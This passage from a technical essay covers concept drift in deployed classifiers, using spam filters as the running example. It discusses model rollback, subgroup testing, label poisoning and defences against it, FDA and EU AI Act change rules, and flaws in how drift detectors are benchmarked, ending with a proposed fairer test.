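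Returning to the old model requires its parameters, its threshold and the code that prepares its inputs, since a later version of that code may change the scores. The old model should also keep running without its decisions taking effect, so that the team notices if it starts being right more often than the new one again when the two disagree. The old model isn't always the safest fallback. If the new spam filter breaks down, delivering everything may do less harm than bringing back a filter that sends the newsletters to spam.

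The drift detector needs a new baseline, because the old error rate describes a different model. If the new filter had erred on 12% of messages from the start, a detector set to catch a rise from 10% to 12% would raise alarms repeatedly. Early estimates of the new rate are rough, since 12 errors in 100 messages are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 20%, so the team should watch only for large rises until a few hundred labels have come in. Monitors that compare inputs also need a new reference sample, or they will keep reporting a change that the new model has already learned.

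### When the average improves and the replacement still fails

Suppose a tenth of the readers never wanted the newsletters. The new cut-off lowers the error rate from 30% to 10% for everyone else and raises it from 10% to 30% for them. The overall error rate falls from 28% to 12%, and the sign test gives strong evidence for the switch. A sample of 100 messages includes only about ten from this group, with two or three disagreements, which is too few to reveal the harm to them.

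The team has to test a group separately to protect it. Six disagreements that all favour the old filter give p ≈ 0.03, and the group produces six disagreements in about 240 messages of total mail. The team can then keep the old filter for those readers, or add the reader's group as an input so that one model can learn both rules. Testing many groups will turn up some losses by chance, so the team should confirm any loss on new messages.

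A replacement can also be more accurate than the current model and still be useless. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others errs on about 1.1% of payments. A candidate that never flags anything errs on only 0.5%, so the sign test favors it. Comparing the costs of the errors, with a missed fraud weighted more heavily than a false flag, prevents this mistake.

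A comparison on recent mail also cannot test how a filter will perform when an old concept returns. If readers want newsletters only in the weeks before Christmas, a filter trained in December does well that month but misclassifies 30% of messages in January.

The team can check the replacement without new labels by running both models on stored mail from every season and listing the messages whose verdicts change. After the newsletter drift, every changed verdict should be on a message with a score between 0.5 and 0.75. The team should explain any other changes before the switch.

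### False examples from an opponent

If the labels come from readers' clicks, spammers can add false ones. Out of 1,000 genuine labels, about 100 are for messages that score above 0.9, and readers mark 90 of these as spam. Just over 80 false "wanted" clicks, added to the 10 genuine ones, would outnumber the spam labels, and a flexible filter retrained on this data would deliver every message scoring above 0.9. The recorded error rate would rise only to about 17%. The CUSUM chart tuned to the newsletters starts to climb at 18.6%, so it would probably not raise an alarm, and the next scheduled retrain would use the false labels. An opponent who wanted to force a retrain would need to supply about 10% of all labels.

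Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three kinds of harm from such poisoning. False examples can force a needless update, block adaptation to real drift, or use up the labelling budget on messages that only look new. They distinguish isolated false examples from a coherent false concept, which is harder to filter out because its examples resemble one another, like those of a real concept. They expect isolated examples to slow adaptation without causing false alarms. The absence of false alarms is doubtful for detectors that monitor errors, since flipping 15% of the spam filter's labels at random raises its recorded error rate from 10% to 22%.

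Their defence is a detector that learns what the data normally look like. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it, including its label:

1. For each small batch of examples, measure the average difference between the originals and the reconstructions.
2. Track the trend of this reconstruction error over recent batches.
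3. Signal drift if the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one.
4. Update the network on the batch, reducing the influence of examples with extreme errors and switching off inputs that look corrupted.

The fourth step provides the protection. Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six synthetic and six real streams, flipping 5–25% of the labels in some runs and inserting up to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each in others. Their detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, and EDDM usually ranked last. Without the protections, the same network did only slightly better than existing detectors. Reducing the influence of extreme examples helped more against flipped labels, and switching off inputs helped more against false concepts.

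The result is promising, but no opponent in these tests adapted to the defence. The method also assumes that attacks are brief and involve few examples, while real drift persists. A patient opponent could therefore imitate real drift, and a real change confined to a few users might look like an attack. The paper's scoring is inconsistent, because its formula measures a loss of robustness but it ranks higher values as better. The accuracy results do favour the same detector as the rankings.

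Ordinary drift alarms are unreliable for detecting poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared EDDM's alarms with the positions of poisoned examples in data from networks of connected devices. When the attack flipped labels, no alarm fell on a poisoned example. When it added noise to the inputs at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms did for one classifier. This measure is strict because an alarm caused by poisoning could easily fall on a clean example shortly afterwards.

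Poisoned data can keep affecting a model after the attack ends. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a system that stores old examples for reuse carries a single corruption into every later update. *ADAPT* (2025), which proposes a malware detection method in which models train on their own predictions, warns that poisoned examples can reinforce wrong predictions. If a team records where each label came from, it can remove a bad source and retrain.

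The side-by-side comparison is a strong defence if staff label its test messages themselves. If the candidate has learned to deliver all mail scored above 0.9 and nothing else has changed, the two filters should disagree on about ten of 100 messages, with the old filter right on about nine of them (p ≈ 0.02). If the newsletter drift happens at the same time, the poisoned candidate errs on 18% of messages and the old filter on 30%, so the candidate may well pass. The list of changed verdicts would still reveal the problem, because it would include messages scored above 0.9.

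### What the rules require

An operator can update a spam filter every night without anyone's permission, but in medicine, and in some other fields in the European Union, the law affects how a model may change after release.

In the United States, makers of medical devices can get advance approval for future changes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by including a change control plan in the device's marketing submission. They can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan contain three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance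 also explains which modifications still need a new submission.

A maker who expects drift can use the plan to set out the retraining data, the size of the comparison, the pass mark and the checks on patient groups. These plans are optional, and most makers do without them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025 that calls the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

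The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan (European Commission, *Article 72*, current text). Drift monitoring would be a natural part of that plan, though the article does not prescribe any detector or threshold. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

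The dates changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to two later dates:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. Article 72 was not postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were. In December 2026, Article 72's monitoring duty has little practical effect because it depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

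Once the requirements apply, a substantially modified system will need a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets them. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A frozen classifier that engineers retrain after an alarm fits this exemption less well, since the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment, so documenting the retraining procedure there should help whether or not the exemption applies.

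A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether retraining the same design on new data counts as a significant change is open to interpretation. Until that is settled, the rule gives some providers a reason to leave an outdated model in place.

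## Testing whether the detector earned the improvement

Comparing a new filter with the old one can show that the new one is better, but not that the drift detector caused the improvement, because replacing the filter at some other time might have helped just as much.

Researchers often run a classifier on a stream twice, first without a detector and then with one that triggers a replacement at every alarm. If accuracy is higher in the second run, they conclude that the detector works. Cerqueira and colleagues call this proxy evaluation. They object that it confuses the detector's quality with the model's adaptability and doesn't show whether the detector found the drifts or how quickly.

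### Labels that repeat

The argument can fail badly on the electricity prices Gama and colleagues used to test DDM. Prices stay above or below their 24-hour average for hours at a time, so the label changes only about once every seven half-hours.

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, scored a rule that ignores the inputs and predicts that the next label will be the same as the last one. The rule was right 85.3% of the time. If successive labels were independent, it would be right 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time, because 58% of the labels are "down".

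| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging (an ensemble of trees) | 88.6% |
| Repeat the last label | 85.3% |
| Classifier with EDDM | 84.9% |
| Classifier with DDM | 82.7% |
| Naive Bayes, no detector | 74.2% |
| Always "down" | 57.5% |

If the detectors controlled naive Bayes classifiers, as DDM did in a later test with the same software, EDDM appears to add almost 11 points and DDM 8.5. Both still did worse than a rule that uses no model. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) collected 16 published results on these data, of which only six beat the rule. The highest, 89.6% for DDM, matches the result of the original one-day test, which had 48 predictions.

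Žliobaitė then considered a detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm with a fixed probability after each label. The classifier also ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every label, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the alarm probability.

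The same thing happens in a stream that never drifts. Suppose half the labels are "spam" and each label matches the one before it with probability 0.9. A classifier that predicts the most common label in the whole history is right about 50% of the time. One that uses only the last three labels is right 83% of the time, and one that uses only the last label is right 90% of the time. A false alarm makes the classifier discard all but the newest examples, which are the informative ones here. This probably explains why EDDM, which raises frequent false alarms, beat DDM on the electricity prices.

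In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (2014), Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues add that false alarms help in this way only if the classifier doesn't already use the dependence between labels. One remedy is therefore to give the classifier the previous label as an extra input.

Several popular test streams have the same problem.

| Stream | Always predict the most common label | Repeat the last label |
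|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 60% | 99% |
| Forest cover | 49% | 95% |
| Electricity prices | 58% | 85% |
| Flight delays | 55% | 58% |
| High-ozone days | 97% | 94% |

Repeating the previous label is a strong baseline on the network data because attacks come in long runs. It is also strong on the forest data, which have no time order. Those data list map cells 30 metres across in geographical order, and neighbouring cells tend to have the same trees. On the ozone data, where 97% of days have the same label, always predicting that label is harder to beat than repeating the previous one, so an evaluator needs both baselines.

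Žliobaitė and colleagues turn the comparison into a score, the Kappa-Temporal statistic:

(classifier's accuracy − accuracy of repeating the last label) / (1 − accuracy of repeating the last label)

The measure is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that only matches the rule, and negative for a worse one. On the electricity prices, leveraging bagging scores 0.22, EDDM −0.03 and DDM −0.18. Bifet and colleagues earlier called this measure Kappa Plus, but the 2014 paper uses the plus sign for a combination with Cohen's kappa. Figures under that symbol are therefore not always comparable.

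In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet showed that a "non-change detector" can improve a classifier's accuracy. He attributed this to the dependence between neighbouring examples and proposed that researchers stop judging detectors by classifiers alone. Komorniczak reports in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) that rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of examples had arrived beat all the drift detectors in Bifet's study.

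### Random alarms on streams with known drifts

A bad detector can look good even without dependence between labels. Komorniczak tested simulated detectors that raise alarms at random on synthetic streams, where the positions of the drifts are known. Each stream had 100,000 examples in 500 batches and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. The classifier trained on the first batch and then did not change until an alarm, when a new one replaced it.

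Accuracy was most closely related to the number of drifts the simulated detector missed, and was higher when it missed fewer. But accuracy also tended to rise with the frequency of false alarms and with the distance between alarms and the nearest drift. The pattern was the same for all five types of classifier. Choosing the detector with the highest accuracy would therefore tend to favor one that misses few drifts, but would not rule out one that raises alarms constantly.

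The spam filter shows how this can happen with independent messages. Suppose the newsletter drift occurs at a random point in a stream of 100,000 messages, and replacing the filter at any time after the drift restores the error rate to 10%. The table gives the average result for each policy.

| Policy | Messages handled by an outdated filter | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 50,000 | 10,000 |
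| Three replacements at random moments | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Three evenly spaced replacements | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Two false alarms and one correct alarm after 60 messages | 60 | 12 |

Random replacement prevents 60% of the extra errors, so the random detector would appear to work if it were compared only with never replacing the filter. Most of its useful alarms come thousands of messages after the drift. A strict scoring rule would count them as false, but they still remove an outdated filter.

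Komorniczak's simulated detectors raised about as many alarms as there were drifts, so the experiment provides little evidence about detectors that raise very few or very many alarms. In further runs with seven stream generators, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection quality on two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL. The drifts in those streams hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, possibly because Komorniczak created them by restarting the generator with a new random seed. In common implementations, a new seed changes which examples the generator draws but not the rule that labels them, so these streams may have contained no real drift.

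Longer detection delays were more strongly associated with higher accuracy under gradual and incremental drift than under abrupt drift. A model trained halfway through a transition learns from a mixture of concepts, so a late alarm may lead to a better replacement.

### The Window Dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue more generally against drift detection, which they call "ill-posed". Most detectors compare an older part of the stream with a newer part. An alarm shows that the two parts differ, but how they differ depends on where the detector divides the stream.

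In their example, the mean of a series of 100 readings rises steadily from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the series in the middle, the two parts average about 2.5 and 7.5. If it splits after reading 90, they average about 4.5 and 9.5. Wherever the split falls, the gap between the averages is half the true change. The window length can also determine whether a detector finds any drift. If readers want newsletters only at weekends, a detector that compares single days will find two drifts a week, and one that compares four-week periods will find none.

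In a real stream, researchers usually can't check whether a detector found real drifts, because nobody recorded when the concept changed. Instead, they treat a rise in accuracy as evidence. They reason that a detector that finds drifts should raise accuracy, so if accuracy rose, the detector must have found drifts. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A detector can also be correct without accuracy rising. If the spam labels become noisier, a detector that reports the change is correct, but replacing the classifier won't help.

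This objection is strong against claims about how many drifts a real stream contains or when each one began, but weaker against the ordinary use of a detector. A spam team only needs to know whether its filter now makes more mistakes than it used to, and it can find out by labelling 200 new messages. Iovine and colleagues define the task this way, as a one-sided test in which only a rise in errors calls for action.

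Gower-Winter and colleagues also ran an experiment on 11 real streams, from 1,600 to 581,012 examples long. They attached DDM, ADWIN, D3 and IBDD to naive Bayes and to a Hoeffding tree, and reset the model at each alarm. They reset other copies on a schedule, usually every 60 examples. The experiment also included the Adaptive Random Forest, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and were retrained on a schedule. All methods used default settings.

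The table gives each method's accuracy on four of the streams and its median rank among all 22 methods across the 11 streams, where 1 is best. The naive Bayes models and Hoeffding trees learn from every label, even if they never reset. D3 here is the version whose own classifier is a Hoeffding tree.

| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, abrupt drift | Insects, incremental drift | Median rank |
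|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, scheduled resets | 86.3 | 81.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 12 |
| Naive Bayes, DDM | 82.4 | 79.3 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 82.3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, D3 | 86.6 | 76.2 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes, IBDD | 86.7 | 82.0 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 10 |
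| Hoeffding tree, no resets | 80.2 | 79.7 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, scheduled resets | 86.0 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 86.1 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 9 |
| Random forest, never retrained | 62.6 | 67.3 | 55.8 | 19.3 | 14 |
| Random forest, retrained on recent data | 81.9 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data | 78.2 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 3 |
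| Adaptive Random Forest | 88.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 58.7 | 2 |

With naive Bayes, scheduled resets had a better median rank than DDM or ADWIN. They clearly beat both detectors on the electricity and forest streams, where labels repeat. With the Hoeffding tree, every detector had a better median rank than scheduled resets, which did no better than no resets.

Scheduled resets did worst on the insect streams. They lowered the Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0% on the abrupt stream and from 48.1% to 33.3% on the incremental one. The interval was probably too short. A model reset every 60 examples has seen only about 30 on average, and this one had to sort insects into six classes using 33 measurements. The schedule reset the tree about 880 times on the abrupt stream, which has five drifts. A forest retrained every 500 examples on the last 500 scored 69.8% on the same stream, so these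 results are stronger evidence against resetting too often than against schedules in general.

The type of classifier mattered more than the way it adapted. The scheduled forests, which contain no detector, outranked every naive Bayes model and Hoeffding tree. Only the Adaptive Random Forest outranked both scheduled forests, and it had the advantage of learning from each label immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues updated it only as often as the scheduled forests, one or the other of the scheduled forests scored highest on each of the 11 streams. The forest that kept all the data scored highest on eight, and the one that used only recent data scored highest on the electricity prices and both insect streams. An operator would still have to choose between the two in advance, and the wrong choice lowered the score by 16 points on one stream.

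These results undermine the assumption that adaptation needs a detector, but they leave open whether a detector's timing helps. The experiment never used a detector to decide when to retrain an ordinary random forest, so it can't show how the forests would have performed if alarms had triggered retraining. Among the simpler models, the detectors and the schedule triggered different numbers of resets, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of good timing from the effect of resetting more or less often.

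### Do detectors save money?

Retraining on a schedule can use a lot of computation and labels. On the electricity prices, the forest that kept all its data retrained about 900 times and processed some 20 million training examples, counting repeats, although the stream has only 45,312. Every example in the stream needed a label. A detector that triggered a handful of retrains at the right moments would use far fewer resources.

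In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell one Android malware family from another while the samples of one family arrived in date order, in batches of 50. They compared a classifier trained once, one retrained at every batch, and one retrained only when a detector found that the inputs had changed. With a small neural network and a detector based on clustering, average accuracy was 82.5% for training once, 96.7% for retraining at every batch, and 94.8% for retraining on detection. Retraining on detection required over 58% fewer models than retraining at every batch.

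That looks like a good trade-off, but none of the three scenarios is a fixed schedule with the same number of retrains. Retraining at every second or third batch would also have avoided training about half of the models or more, and perhaps lost as little accuracy. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose the classifiers' settings on the test samples and picked the detector's threshold from those that gave the best trade-offs in hindsight. An operator would have to choose both beforehand.

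*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) has the same gap. It tests models that forecast demand for computing capacity, comparing monthly retraining with retraining when a detector raises an alarm. Using the alarms halved the number of retrains and made the forecasts more accurate for half of the series. For one machine, monthly retraining was usually much better, perhaps because the detector missed some of the changes. A team would also need to know whether retraining every two months would have done as well as using the alarms.

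Detectors can also use more energy than they save. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that two oversensitive detectors on Google's data used more energy than scheduled retraining, and one of them lowered AUROC by 1%. On Alibaba's data, another detector never found drift, so running it would have used energy and given the same accuracy as a model that was never retrained.

Dasari's simulations come closer to a fair test because each policy had the same allowance of retrains. On network traffic with abrupt drift, the schedule reached 88.4%, compared with 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN. The schedule also led on loan records, but only by about a point over ADWIN on average. However, ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance on synthetic gradual drift, so its 16-point deficit there partly reflects fewer retrains. Leaving retrains unused still counts against ADWIN if they have no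 other value, but if each one costs money, an operator needs to know how a schedule would have done with the same small number.

Before settling on his datasets, Dasari tried the ADWIN detector on card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 configurations, the detector used its entire retraining allowance on false alarms before the chosen drift point.

### What an alarm tells people

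Accuracy after replacement measures only part of a detector's value. Unlike a replacement schedule, an alarm also prompts a team to look for a cause, such as a broken feed or a new kind of attack.

An alarm can help a team decide when to investigate even if most alarms are false. Suppose drift begins on one day in 100, and a detector catches every drift on the day it begins but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days. About one alarm in six is then genuine. If the team investigated on random days instead, one check in 100 would find a new drift. The team may well accept five unnecessary checks for each drift it finds.

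Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no alarm doesn't show where the change is or how it is unfolding. They consider detection misdirected rather than pointless, and want research to focus on those questions. Separate detectors for the junk folder, the inbox and each group of users would partly answer this objection, because the first to respond would roughly locate the change. However, the evidence for this benefit comes mainly from reasoning and individual cases. None of the experiments above measured whether people found and fixed faults sooner because of an alarm.

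### When schedules are too slow or learn from bad data

A schedule can leave a long gap between a drift and the next retrain, and the detector's advantage in the spam table comes entirely from closing that gap. Dasari's recurring drift should favour alarms for the same reason, because the concept switched every 1,000 examples and a fixed schedule matched the switches only by luck. But alarms did better there only by a margin that could be due to chance.

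Some models may need detectors more than others. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) explains that a Hoeffding tree grows without pruning, so a permanent change in concept leaves it with branches that no longer apply. The results of the experiment by Gower-Winter and colleagues fit this explanation, since all their detectors had modestly better median ranks than the tree that never reset.

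The argument about bad data is sound only if someone investigates the alarm. If a software fault has halved every spam score, an alarm that triggers retraining automatically will build the fault into the next filter, as a nightly retrain would, but sooner. A team can also check the feed before a scheduled retrain, but a detector can prompt that check on the day of the fault, perhaps weeks earlier.

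### A fairer test

A team that wants to know whether its detector is worth keeping can replay several months of stored, labelled data in their original order and do the following:

1. Run the detector with the replacement procedure it would use in service. Count the replacements, K, and record the accuracy.
2. Run the same classifier without any replacements.
3. Score the simple rules: always predict the most common label, and repeat the last label that would have arrived by then.
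4. Run the classifier with K evenly spaced replacements. Repeat this with several different starting points, because one schedule might fall just after a drift by luck.
5. Run the classifier with K replacements at random moments, about 200 times.
6. Compare the detector's accuracy with all of these.

Everything except the timing has to stay the same, including the label delay, the amount of training data and the time needed to install a new model. Dasari's error-threshold policy shows why installation time matters. With the same trigger, its accuracy after an abrupt drift was 49.3% with fast retraining and 71.7% with slow retraining. With fast retraining, it used about 12 retrains on noise before the drift and had none left afterwards. Slow retraining blocked many of the early triggers because only one retrain could run at a time, which left about four for after the drift.

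The random runs give a simple significance test. If the detector has no skill in timing, its accuracy should be equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. If 9 of 199 random runs do at least as well as the detector, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (199 + 1), or 5%. Alarms often come in clusters, which waste replacements, so a stricter test shifts the detector's whole sequence of alarms along the stream by a random amount, wrapping round at the end. This preserves the gaps between alarms and breaks only their connection with the data.

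If repeating the last label does better, the team should add the previous label to the classifier's inputs, provided it arrives in time, and start again. But on one stream that Gower-Winter and colleagues used, repeating the last label was right 0.0% of the time, so the label must almost always have changed from one example to the next. Predicting whichever label has most often followed the last one would be a better baseline there.

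For the newsletter drift in the spam table, a detector that triggers three replacements has to result in fewer extra errors than the schedule's 2,500, not just fewer than the 10,000 from never replacing the filter. One drift is too little evidence to judge the detector in general, so the team should repeat the test with drifts injected at many points. It should also report detection delay and false alarms separately, since a detector that beats the random runs may still raise too many false alarms to use as a warning. If the detector only ties with the schedule, the team can retrain on the schedule and keep the detector to alert staff.
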